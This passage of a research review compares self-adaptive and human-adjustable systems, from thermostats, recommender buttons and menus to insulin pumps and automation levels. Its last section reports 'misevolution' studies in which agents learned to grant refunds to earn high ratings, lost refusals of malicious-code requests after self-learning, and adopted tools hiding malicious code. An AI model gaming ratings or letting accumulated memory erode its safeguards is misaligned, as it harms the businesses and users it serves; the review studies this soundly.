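In *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software*, Mackay (1991) studied 51 staff members of Project Athena, a campus computing project at MIT, over four months. They included secretaries, managers and programmers, who could change almost everything on their Unix workstations, from fonts to keyboard commands. Mackay interviewed them and automatically recorded their changes.

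Mackay concluded that many people don't take advantage of customization features, but her results don't show that customized software was rare. Some participants customized every few days and others once in six months, and all of them used at least some customization files borrowed from colleagues. In an earlier paper, *Patterns of Sharing Customizable Software*, she found that a small percentage of people did most of the sharing. Some of them were skilled software engineers, who were usually the first to try new software. A control that only a few people understand can therefore be useful to many, if those few can share their settings.

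The most common barrier was lack of time, which 63% of participants mentioned without prompting. They often meant that they would not risk spending an unknown amount of time on a change. A third said that customizing was too hard. People most often customized because they noticed that they kept repeating the same actions or because they wanted to restore the old behaviour after a system change (43% each). Everyone who had customized had done so partly to keep the software working as before. Designers may overlook that people need controls for removing new features they never asked for. Mackay also found that people were most likely to customize when they first learned a program, before they knew enough to do it well.

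Programmable thermostats provide evidence on a much larger scale. *How People Actually Use Thermostats*, by Meier, Aragon and colleagues, cites data that the manufacturer Carrier gathered remotely from 35,471 of its thermostats in New York and California. Of these, 47% were following a programme and 53% were on "hold", which keeps one temperature until somebody changes it, as on a manual thermostat. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *One in eight U.S. homes uses a programmed thermostat* (2017) reports that in 2015 more than two-thirds of US households with central air conditioning and a programmable thermostat controlled the temperature without programming the thermostat. ENERGY STAR, the US efficiency label, stopped covering programmable thermostats in 2009 because of doubts about whether they saved energy.

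Surveys may overstate how much people use such controls. Meier and colleagues had staff from a home-insulation charity interview 20 low-income families in Wisconsin and photograph their thermostats.

Most of the families (85%) said they used the programming features, but the photographs showed only 30% of the thermostats running a programme. Although the sample is tiny, the gap is a reason to prefer recorded settings to questionnaires. Some people in a separate set of interviews avoided the device altogether, one because "I don't want to mess it up."

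People use controls that are easy to reach. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) analysed trials in which 1,385 Californian households either received a Honeywell smart thermostat, which they could schedule and operate remotely, or kept their old one. Over 18 months, the new thermostats had no significant effect on energy use, although engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas. On average, the schedules people set were in line with official advice on saving energy, but households overrode them about 1.7 times a day, usually with a less efficient temperature. The controls failed as a way to save energy, but they worked for someone who felt cold and turned up the heating.

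Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought the first Nest, a thermostat that learns a schedule so people don't have to program one. Ten households also kept diaries. Most people were happy with the Nest overall, mainly because of its design and phone app. Nine said it remembered their temperatures well enough, but eight said the learning didn't work well.

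The main complaint was that the Nest could not distinguish a one-off adjustment from a habit. One man turned the temperature down when his pregnant daughter visited, and the thermostat recorded this as a daily preference. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. Others worked around the problem. One erased a schedule that was "all over the map", then limited himself to three temperature changes a day to give the Nest less to memorize. When he later deleted the temporary changes it had stored, the Nest stopped learning, and he assumed this was his fault.

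Nearly all the main users in these households were men, and most were technically skilled, so less expert owners might well have struggled more. Yang and Newman suggest letting people mark an adjustment as an exception that the system should not learn from, but they admit that people may not know at the time whether a change is an exception. Google's later Suggestions setting instead asks the owner first.

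### Do feedback buttons work?

YouTube's recommendations adapt to what each person watches, and its buttons are supposed to let people correct them. In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested four of these controls: "Don't recommend channel", "Remove from watch history", "Dislike" and "Not interested". Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* explains that volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. The software randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. In four of the groups, clicking the button sent YouTube the signal for one of the four controls, a different one for each group, while in the control group it sent nothing.

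The researchers then paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended afterwards. If the two were too similar, they counted the pair as a bad recommendation. Research assistants labelled about 40,000 pairs. If $r_b$ is the rate of bad recommendations in the group using a given button and $r_c$ is the rate in the control group, the share prevented is

$$1 - \frac{r_b}{r_c}.$$

Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, which reports 22,722 participants, found that the best button reduced bad recommendations by 43% and the worst by 11%. Bad recommendations made up only about 2.3% of pairs in the control group. If the same reductions applied to all recommendations, the best button would lower that share to about 1.3% and the worst to about 2.0%.

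*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a very different ranking from tests with simulated users, also run in 2022. Each simulated account watched 40 videos on one political or anti-religious topic, then used a single control 40 times. The paper also includes a survey of US adults about which buttons they knew.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in homepage videos on the topic (Liu and colleagues) | US adult users aware of it (Liu and colleagues) |
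|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% on watched videos, 30% on recommended ones | 94% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% |

"Not interested" was the least effective control in Mozilla's test but the most effective in Liu and colleagues' simulation, probably because people and scripts behave differently. The simulated users pressed the button repeatedly and watched nothing else between presses. Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when they felt like it and kept using YouTube, perhaps watching similar videos. The measurements also differed. Liu and colleagues looked at the top ten homepage recommendations straight after the last press, whereas Mozilla tracked recommendations for weeks and included the sidebar beside each video, where the buttons had less effect. In the simulation, no control significantly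 reduced recommendations on the topic in that sidebar.

Mozilla's experiment is the better guide to what an ordinary user can expect, because it involved real people with mixed interests. The simulation shows that the homepage responds if a user is persistent enough, though it used only five accounts for each combination of control and topic. Mozilla goes beyond its data when it suggests that YouTube isn't really interested in what users want, because the experiment measured only what the buttons did, not why YouTube gave them so little weight.

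Mozilla also noticed that the two more effective controls resemble instructions, while "Dislike" and "Not interested" only express a preference. Even after volunteers pressed "Don't recommend channel", the clearest instruction, the share of recommendations from that channel fell from about 0.4% to 0.1%, though a user might expect zero. Some volunteers may have watched the channel again through a search, but Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

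Volunteers gave more feedback when the button was easier to reach. Those who saw the one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own menus. That difference was not statistically significant, because a few very active people made the data too noisy. Among participants who gave feedback at most 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, and the difference was significant.

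In TikTok experiments published in May 2026, Kaplan and colleagues used a better method to isolate the effect of a button. They trained accounts to receive videos on cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts. The copies started out alike, so later differences came mostly from how they behaved. In one cooking test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the videos shown to accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested", about the same as for an account with no history. Across 15 further runs, "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in ten and tied with it in the rest.

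The "Not Interested" button works, but people have to find it by pressing and holding a video or opening the Share menu. Its effect can also wear off. When accounts that had been skipping a topic began watching it again, the topic returned in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. This was less common after accounts had used "Not Interested". A good recommender should arguably bring cooking videos back, since people change their minds. But someone trying to stop gambling most needs the earlier request to be respected during a lapse, and TikTok's feed gives considerable weight to the latest behaviour.

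### What EU law has changed

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a version of their service that doesn't use profiling, according to EU DisinfoLab's *David vs Goliath in the DSA era*. Meta provided this option on Facebook and Instagram, but the profiled feed came back when users moved around the app or reopened it. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over this.

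On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep a user's choice in place, according to DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025). An AFP report on SpaceDaily put the penalty for disobeying at €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it fundamentally disagreed and would appeal, but it changed the interface for Dutch users in January 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026).

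Meta withdrew part of its appeal before the hearing, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgment of 10 March 2026, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*. The court called the automatic reset a "dark pattern" (a deceptive design) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, as Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds* reports. The case established that offering a setting isn't enough if the product keeps reversing it.

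A chronological feed, however, does little for someone who enjoys recommended cooking videos and only wants to stop seeing videos about dieting. The European Commission has begun to address that problem by examining the recommender itself. On 6 November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced the "rabbit hole effect", in which repeated recommendations of similar videos expose people to harmful sequences, such as those about sadness or body image. The Commission had already issued preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design in February and on the protection of minors in July (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). If it confirms the November finding, TikTok will have to reduce the risk for everyone, including people who never change their settings.

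### Plain-language instructions and memory

Typed requests remove one of the barriers Mackay found, because a person who can describe a change no longer has to know which file or menu controls it. They help less with lack of time, because someone still has to notice the problem, write the instruction and check that it works. People may again rely on a few enthusiasts to write and share good instructions.

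Instructions are also less dependable than settings. Claude Code doesn't enforce its instruction files, so a user can't count on the model to follow every line. An instruction can also affect work it wasn't meant for, as ACE's lessons seem to have done when different kinds of task shared a playbook. A model wrote those lessons, so they are only indirect evidence about instructions from people, but a user who adds "keep answers short" for email may also get a short answer when asking for a detailed report.

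Memory controls let users correct what an assistant has stored about them. ChatGPT keeps a list of saved memories, which users can read and delete one by one. Deleting a conversation doesn't remove a memory saved from it, so the user has to delete both. In April 2025 OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on past conversations more generally, with a separate switch to turn this off. The switch gives coarser control than the list because it stops the adaptation but doesn't let users inspect or correct the inference behind a particular answer. Users can also open a temporary chat, which doesn't use saved memories or add to them.

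Claude Code stores its automatic notes as text files that users can open and edit. This allows more precise corrections, but someone has to read the files. Deleting an entry also may not remove all its effects. In Mozilla's test, removing a video from YouTube's watch history, a comparable record, prevented only 29% of bad recommendations. Assistants and recommenders use their records differently, so that figure doesn't apply to assistants, but it is a good reason to test whether an assistant's answers change after a deletion.

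## Which approach performs better when the two are compared?

Human-adjustable tools have usually matched or beaten self-adaptive ones when people set them up, and more people preferred them. Self-adaptive tools did better for people who left the settings alone and, in some experiments, for people searching through a lot of unfamiliar material. Many of the differences are small, and most direct comparisons involve a few dozen people. In medicine, trials show that a self-adaptive insulin pump can improve blood sugar, but they don't show that it works better than a pump whose settings people adjust.

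### Three menus and 27 students

Findlater and McGrenere's experiment is still one of the clearest comparisons. They gave 27 students three versions of a "split menu", which shows up to four items in a top section and the rest below. In the static version, the four items never changed. In the self-adaptive version, the software kept two frequently used and two recently used items at the top. In the human-adjustable version, the top section started empty, and students filled it by clicking arrows beside the items.

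The tasks came from a log of an administrative assistant's work in Microsoft Word. Findlater and McGrenere changed the names, so "New" in the File menu became "Paris" in a menu called Cities. This kept the pattern of real work but stopped students from relying on what they knew about Word. Each student made the same 200 selections twice with each menu, in a warm-up block and then in a second block that provided the results. Students could customize the adjustable menu only in the break between them.

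| Average seconds for the second block | All 27 students | The 22 who customized to suit the task | The other five (calculated from the averages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 306.5 | 301.8 | 327.4 |
| Human-adjustable | 318.8 | 300.7 | 398.4 |
| Self-adaptive | 331.6 | 326.9 | 352.6 |

Each student used the three menus in one of three orders. In every order, students were 21 to 29 seconds faster with the static menu than with the self-adaptive one. They were 27 to 29 seconds faster with the adjustable menu than with the self-adaptive one, but only when they had already used another menu. When the adjustable menu came first, it was 42 seconds slower than the static menu and not significantly different from the self-adaptive one. Error rates were about the same for all three menus.

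The order in which students used the menus mattered because it affected who customized. Three students didn't customize at all, and two filled the top section of only one of the three menus. Four of these five had started with the adjustable menu. Students who used it later had already seen how convenient it was to have common items at the top, and some people apparently need such an example before they see the point of customizing. Difficulty can't explain much of this, since customizing took one click per item.

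The static menu had an advantage that a real product would lack, because Findlater and McGrenere knew all 200 selections beforehand and put the four most frequent items at the top. The self-adaptive menu started with the same four, so its early swaps replaced items chosen with knowledge of the whole task. The experiment was therefore a hard test for self-adaptation. It also makes the students' own customizing look good, since the 22 who customized properly were as fast with their own menus as with the ideal static menu.

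The last column of the table favours self-adaptation. Students who customized the adjustable menu saved 26 seconds compared with the self-adaptive menu, but the five who didn't customize it lost 46 seconds. On these figures, the self-adaptive menu would have the better average if more than about 36% of users left the adjustable one alone. Five students are too few to estimate that threshold reliably, but the evidence on thermostats showed that many people do leave such controls alone.

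The timings also leave out the work of customizing, which took an average of 142 seconds. The number of 200-selection blocks needed to win that time back is

$$n = \frac{142}{326.9 - 300.7} \approx 5.4,$$

or nearly 1,100 selections. In the assistant's log, 200 selections covered about four weeks, so someone with those habits would need roughly five months to break even.

People still liked having control. Fifteen students preferred the adjustable menu, eight the self-adaptive one and four the static one. The adjustable menu's lead over the self-adaptive one was not statistically significant, but 15 students named the self-adaptive menu as the most frustrating and only one named the adjustable menu. Sixteen thought they had been most efficient with the adjustable menu, although the static one was at least as fast.

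### Six weeks with Microsoft Word

McGrenere, Baecker and Booth (2002), in *An Evaluation of a Multiple Interface Design Solution for Bloated Software*, followed 20 people who used Word 2000 for their own work, rather than testing them in a laboratory with a break set aside for customizing. For four weeks, the participants had a version with two interfaces, one with every function and one with only the functions they had chosen. The personal interface started with six functions, and a button switched between the two. The participants then went back to Word's own self-adaptive menus for two weeks.

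Of the 19 participants with complete records, 14 added all the functions they used frequently to the personal interface and spent at least half their word-processing time in it. When asked to rank the versions at the end, 13 of the 20 participants put the adjustable one first, four chose Word's ordinary full menus and three chose the self-adaptive menus. Of the seven who didn't choose the adjustable version, six had given up on personalizing because it took too long.

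The participants felt less in control when they returned to the self-adaptive menus, although their overall satisfaction did not change significantly. Seven had to be told that Word's short menus had been adapting to them. Six of those seven were in the half of the group that disliked software with many features, and that half also ranked the self-adaptive menus lower. McGrenere and colleagues take this as a sign that people dislike adaptation more when they don't know it is happening.

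The field study's evidence is weaker than the laboratory result in two ways. Everyone used the versions in the same order, so the results could partly reflect the novelty of the new version or annoyance at losing it. The researchers also recorded how people felt and how they used the interfaces, but not whether they finished documents faster. The field study does show that people will customize a program they use every week if doing so is easy, which the laboratory experiment could not establish.

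### Searching through longer lists

People can learn a menu with 15 items, but an online shop may contain far too many products to learn, and self-adaptation has done better there. For *A Platform for Investigating Effectiveness for Static, Adaptable, Adaptive, and Mixed-Initiative Environments* (2008), Al-Omar and Rigas built four versions of a shop and tested each with a different group of 15 people. The self-adaptive version moved an item to the top of its list when a user clicked it. In the adjustable version, users arranged the page themselves. The mixed-initiative version moved items automatically but let users lock a list, although three clicks would still move an item in a locked list.

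Users had to find products that met a set of requirements within a time limit. The mixed-initiative group left 8 searches incomplete, the self-adaptive group 33, the adjustable group 44 and the static group 83. The self-adaptive version did better than the adjustable one on medium-difficulty searches but worse on easy ones.

The results were nearly reversed for a second set of tasks, called "learnable" in the paper. Eleven people completed all of these tasks with the adjustable version, nine with the mixed-initiative one, three with the static one and two with the self-adaptive one. Al-Omar and Rigas attribute this to list items that moved without users noticing.

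These numbers need some caution because the paper also reports that 23 users failed to complete all tasks in the self-adaptive condition, which had only 15 users. That count may include the same people at several levels of difficulty. The large gap between the static shop and the others is probably real, but the smaller gap between 33 and 44 incomplete searches is less certain.

Al Omar's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive, Adaptable, and Mixed-Initiative in Interactive Systems* (2009), includes a study of the same design and then tests menus with 17 and 29 items. As the number of items increased, the self-adaptive and mixed-initiative designs became more useful and the adjustable one became less useful. This makes sense because a long list takes more work to arrange, and the user has to find the right items before moving them.

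The static design performed worst in the shop but best in Findlater and McGrenere's experiment. One difference is that their static menu already held the items each student would need. A static design can therefore perform well or badly depending on whether its designer knows what people will do.

### Who should set the level of automation?

In more automated systems, the setting that changes may be how much the machine does on its own, and either the operator or the system can control it. Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues compared these two methods of control in a simulation where one person supervised several unmanned aircraft. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarizes this experiment and several related ones from the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

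Operators had several jobs, including assigning aircraft to tasks, planning routes and analysing images. In the self-adaptive condition, the software raised the level of automation for image analysis when an operator's performance fell and lowered it when performance improved. In the adjustable condition, operators could change the level themselves at any time. The software waited for the operator's consent at the medium level, but at the highest level it acted on its recommendation unless the operator vetoed it.

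Operators who set the level of automation themselves were slightly better at a separate task of noticing changes on the screen, but took slightly longer to analyse images. Kidwell and colleagues also found that controlling the level increased operators' workload and made them more confident in their decisions. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing a level keeps people alert to what is going on but also adds to their work. Highly extraverted operators tended to choose the highest level of automation, while less extraverted ones chose the level that required their consent. A single fixed default would therefore have suited some operators better than others.

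In earlier experiments in the same programme, operators analysed images faster and more accurately when the level of automation adapted to their performance than when it was fixed. In the first of these experiments, they also said the adaptation reduced their workload. But the software may not have needed to respond to performance. In a later experiment with 24 people, one group's automation changed according to performance and another's changed on a timer, and the two groups did not perform significantly differently. Perhaps any change in the level helps to hold people's attention. However, with so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and the performance-based group also had more changes.

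Findings on workload are mixed. In another comparison, 36 people ran a simulated industrial process for four hours, partly under noise. Neither approach clearly improved performance. As in the aircraft simulation, people who controlled the automation themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident. But in this study, people whose automation changed according to their performance had the heaviest workload, along with more fatigue and anxiety. A change in the automation may be stressful when it is also a sign that the person is doing badly.

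*Teaming with Technology*, a 2025 review of adaptive automation, is consistent with parts of both results. Across the studies it covers, adaptive automation reduced workload and moderately improved performance. Problems arose mainly when systems switched automation levels in response to performance and did so at a bad moment or without making the reason clear. The review favours changes that people can see and quickly override.

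More recent work with an AI teammate also supports automatic adjustment, but compares it with a weaker alternative, a fixed level of autonomy. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes a computer game in which 50 people each worked with a simulated robot to sort deliveries in an office. The robot either stayed at one of several levels of autonomy or switched between them according to rules based on the situation. Teams scored highest with the switching robot, and people rated it the most intelligent.

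People could not choose the level of autonomy in that game, so the result doesn't show that automatic switching beats human control. Automatic switching might do better if people choose badly or don't choose at all. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* also cites an experiment in which people chose how much autonomy to give software that switched electricity tariffs. Half raised it to semi-autonomous, the rest left it at the lowest level, and nobody chose full autonomy.

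Giving people more choice doesn't always improve results, even when they use it. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it gave them more information about how it worked. But letting them choose how much information to see made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did.

### Do people accept a tool more readily if they can change its answers?

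A tool helps only if people are willing to use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether a little control makes people more willing to rely on an imperfect algorithm. Participants changed a model's answers rather than the model itself, so the study did not test a fully human-adjustable tool. But it helps explain why people might prefer such tools even where the adjustments do little good.

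Participants predicted how well high-school students had done on a mathematics test, and more accurate predictions earned them more money. They could use a statistical model that they knew was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could alter each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of its 20 predictions.

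The second experiment, with 816 people, varied the amount of control. When people couldn't change the model's predictions, 47% chose to use it, compared with 71% when they could change them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. A change of 2 percentiles is small compared with the model's typical error of 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some control over the result but not to have needed much.

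The control increased accuracy mostly by persuading people to use the model. If a share $p$ of people use the model with an average error of $e_m$, and the rest rely on their own judgement with an average error of $e_h$, the overall error is

$$E = p\,e_m + (1-p)\,e_h.$$

A third experiment, in which 818 people made two rounds of predictions, provides rough values for the errors. In the second round, people who relied on their own judgement were wrong by 24.5 percentiles on average, those who used the unchanged model by 18.2, and those who could alter it by up to 10 percentiles by 17.9. Combining these errors with the acceptance rates from the second experiment gives an overall error of 21.5 for the unalterable model and 19.8 for the alterable one. If acceptance had stayed at 47%, the ability to alter predictions would have reduced the error only to 21.4. (The figures come from different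 experiments, so this is an illustration and not a measured result.)

Unlimited control helped less. In the same round, people who could change the model's predictions as much as they liked had an average error of 20.3, because they moved further from the model. Yet in the first round they were no more satisfied than people who could make only small changes. For a task like this, a designer could therefore limit adjustments without making users much less satisfied. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that larger changes may help when people have relevant information that the model lacks.

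*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. The model's predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average, and some participants could change them by up to 50. The researchers also showed half the groups charts of how the weather and the time of day affected the model's predictions. As in the earlier test, being able to change the predictions made people significantly more willing to use the model, but seeing the charts did not.

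In that experiment, 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. People with access could sometimes correct the model's mistakes, so Bohlen and colleagues did not treat every departure from its predictions as a sign of distrust.

### Insulin pumps that learn and pumps that people set

Errors have more serious consequences in automated insulin delivery. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to take it to control their blood sugar. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which damages the body over time and can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a medical emergency. Too much can make blood sugar so low that a person becomes confused or unconscious. An automated system combines a glucose sensor, a pump and software that changes the dose every few minutes.

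All such systems act without needing approval each time, so they have considerable autonomy of action. They differ in who adapts the system to the person. The iLet, also called the bionic pancreas, needs only the user's body weight to start. According to *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a report on a diabetes congress, it then makes all dosing decisions itself. Users announce meals but don't count carbohydrates. The iLet adjusts later doses based on how the person's blood sugar responds.

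Control-IQ, which runs on Tandem pumps, also adjusts insulin delivery automatically, but it works from settings that the user and a clinician enter, including the background insulin rate, the insulin dose per gram of carbohydrate, and how far one unit lowers blood sugar. Loop, a free open-source app, uses similar settings and lets users choose their own target range. If someone's insulin needs rise permanently, the iLet should gradually adapt. With Control-IQ or Loop, the automatic doses may cover part of the increase, but someone has to notice the problem and change the settings to correct it properly.

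The main iLet trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, randomly assigned 219 people to the iLet and 107 to their usual insulin delivery plus a glucose sensor. The main Control-IQ trial, published in the same journal in 2019, assigned 112 people to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor without it. The largest study of Loop, published in 2021, had no comparison group. It followed 558 people who had chosen to use the app.

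The studies reported three main outcomes. The first is HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over two to three months, where lower is generally better. The second is time in range, the share of the day when blood sugar is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The third is severe low-sugar events, in which a person needs someone else's help.

| | iLet | Control-IQ | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and design | 13 weeks, randomized | Six months, randomized | Six months, before and after |
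| HbA1c | From 7.9% to 7.3%; stayed at 7.7% in the comparison group | 0.33 percentage points lower than in the comparison group | From 6.8% to 6.5% |
| Time in range | 11 percentage points higher than in the comparison group | From 61% to 71%; stayed at 59% in the comparison group | From 67% to 73% |
| Severe low-sugar events per 100 person-years | 17.7, compared with 10.8 in the comparison group | None in either group | 18.7 |

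The systems can't be ranked fairly by the fall in HbA1c because their users started at different levels. iLet users had the largest fall, but they started at 7.9%, while Loop users started at 6.8% and had much less room to improve. Loop users had also chosen a system that they had to set up themselves, so they were probably more skilled and motivated than most. Loop might do worse for people who don't want to manage its settings.

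The trials also had different comparison groups. In the iLet trial, "usual" insulin delivery ranged from injections to automated pumps, while everyone in the Control-IQ comparison group had a pump and a sensor, so the improvements in the two trials don't measure the same thing. The trials also differed in length and in minimum age, which was six in the iLet trial and 14 in the Control-IQ trial.

Severe low-sugar events are even harder to compare because they are rare. The iLet figures correspond to about ten events in the iLet group and three in the smaller comparison group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial was too small to establish whether the iLet is more dangerous.

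In a later study, 90 people from the main trial's comparison group switched to the iLet for 13 weeks. Their HbA1c and average blood sugar fell, and their time in range rose. *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association* reports two severe low-sugar events during this period, or about nine per 100 person-years. That rate reflects a single adult, who had both events and had also had two during the earlier 13 weeks of usual care. One child developed ketoacidosis after the insulin delivery tube failed, a fault the software could not have prevented by learning.

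*Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a review of four 13-week studies with 90 to 324 participants each, found that HbA1c fell by about 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, time in range rose, and low blood sugar and other adverse events increased very little. However, the review may count some people more than once. Its smallest study has the same number of participants as the study of people who switched after the main trial, and may be the same study.

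None of these trials compared the iLet directly with Control-IQ or Loop. Even a trial that did would compare whole products, with different software, doses and targets. To isolate the effect of self-adaptation, researchers would need to compare two versions of one system with the same sensor, pump and target, one that adjusts its own settings and one that people adjust. The current evidence supports the iLet as an improvement on usual care, particularly for people who find carbohydrate counting and settings a burden, but without such a trial it doesn't settle whether a skilled user would do better with more control.

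### What decides the result?

Most of these results depend on how often the adaptation is right, how well people can do the job themselves, and what a surprise costs them. For a self-adaptive menu, the average time saved per selection is roughly

$$G = p\,s - (1-p)\,l - c,$$

where $p$ is the share of selections for which the menu has moved the right item, $s$ is the time saved when it has, $l$ is the time lost when it hasn't, and $c$ is the time a user spends checking whether anything has moved. Imagine that a correct prediction saves one second and a wrong one loses half a second. Without any checking, the menu helps if it is right more than 33% of the time. If the user also spends 0.3 seconds checking before each selection, it has to be right more than 53% of the time.

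Wrong predictions can also make people trust the right ones less. Al-Omar and Rigas describe a 2005 experiment by Tsandilas and Schraefel on lists that highlighted suggested items or shrank the others. When the suggestions were less accurate, people had more trouble finding even the correctly suggested items. In the formula, a lower $p$ also raised $c$.

The effort of checking matters more as people learn where things are. In 1985, Greenberg and Witten tested a telephone directory that made frequently used names easier to reach. Their 26 participants, who were new to the directory, took 35% less time per selection than with a fixed version and made 40% fewer errors per menu. When Trevellyan and Browne repeated the test with many more selections, people eventually began to do better with the fixed version, presumably because they had memorized the key presses. This result is only suggestive,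 because they tested just four people on each version. But some of Findlater and McGrenere's students likewise said that the self-adaptive menu was fast until they knew where things were.

Skill matters most for adjustable tools, because customizing saves time only if people do it well. An experiment by Bunt and colleagues in 2004 confirmed that they don't always, as five students failed to customize properly and would have been better off with the self-adaptive menu. Adjusting an insulin pump also takes skill, and a badly chosen setting does more harm than wasting a few seconds. Self-adaptation is therefore more attractive for people who lack the time or knowledge to choose settings, if the system can learn safely from its mistakes.

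All these quantities are harder to measure for AI assistants, because a lesson the assistant has learned may affect many tasks. The *AgentStream* experiments compared self-adapting agents only with locked ones, so they don't show whether a few instructions written by a competent user would have helped more. A fair test would give one group of agents automatic memory and another group instructions that people could edit, then measure both the tasks completed and the time people spent writing and correcting the instructions. It would need to run for weeks, because the agent's notes and the user's knowledge of its habits both take time to build up.

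## What goes wrong when a system learns from use, and when it does not?

A system that learns from use can drift into behaviour nobody intended, because it repeats whatever earned good feedback, including shortcuts and mistakes. A system that doesn't learn avoids this drift, but its answers go out of date as the world changes.

### A refund policy nobody chose

Imagine a shop whose customer-service agent gives a refund in 10% of cases. (The example is illustrative and its numbers are invented.) Customers give refunds a good rating 90% of the time and other replies a good rating 60% of the time. After each round, the agent reweights its behaviour by these ratings. If $p_n$ is the share of refunds after $n$ rounds, then

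$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.6}\right)^{n}.$$

The odds of a refund grow 1.5-fold each round, so the share of cases refunded reaches 14% after one round, 56% after six and about 86% after ten, although no one chose that policy. Good ratings rise from 63% to 86% over the same period, so a manager who watches only customer satisfaction sees steady improvement. If a refund costs €40, the bill for 1,000 cases, which the agent never measured, rises from €4,000 to about €34,600.

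A smaller gap in ratings would only slow the drift. If refunds earned a good rating 66% of the time, they would still make up half of all replies after about 23 rounds. To stop refunds from spreading, the shop would have to lower their ratings by at least a third. Someone would first have to notice that refunds cost money that the ratings don't reflect.

### Misevolution by four routes

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this experiment with a real model in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They coined the term *misevolution* for self-adaptation that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour, and looked for it in each part of an agent that can change: memory, model, tools and workflow.

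In the refund test, an agent built on the open model Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds and saved its experiences. The researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became unsafe. According to the logs, the agent had shortly before refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating, and it then began treating refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The invented shop drifts smoothly because it averages many ratings, but one saved experience can change an agent's behaviour, so a check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

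A larger test covered 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. This time the researchers wrote the past experiences themselves, put them into the agent's memory and asked a new question. In one medical case, the agent only reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Across seven models, an average of 71.8% of replies were unsafe, compared with none when the models had no memory. The test shows how strongly a bad history can affect a model's replies, but because the researchers wrote that history, it doesn't show how often agents build one up themselves.

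Memories from ordinary work can also weaken an agent's refusals. SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. With these strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of 160 requests for malicious code, down from 99.4% before. The share it fulfilled harmfully rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, and the remaining quarter of its replies counted as neither refusals nor harmful successes.

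Shao and colleagues studied changes to the model itself by testing models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model learns by solving coding problems it sets itself. All of these models became less safe, even though the training data they generated contained nothing explicitly harmful. Checks every ten steps over 200 steps of training showed that safety declined gradually. Another agent, which had learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

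The tool experiments gave agents two similar tasks in a row. In one pair, the first task was to unpack a harmless archive, and the agent might write a small tool to do it. The second archive could contain a file path designed to overwrite a system file. Across 25 such pairs and eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, either because the tool was flawed or because they used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

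Agents were even worse at judging other people's code. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, the most careful of six models refused only 7.3% of the time to turn these copies into tools. This is a serious weakness in an agent that collects its own tools. The test measures how easily agents accept bad code, but it doesn't compare the agents with an earlier state, so it can't show whether learning made them worse.

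For workflows, the researchers ran AFlow, the automated search described earlier, on a set of coding problems. Afterwards, the agent refused 5.6% of requests for malicious code, down from 36.3%, and fulfilled 83.1%, up from 54.4%. The winning workflow, which wrote three answers and chose one, looked harmless, but its selection step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which for a malicious request was often the most harmful. The agent was already unsafe before the search, so the search worsened an existing problem.

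Shao and colleagues tried a simple fix for each route:

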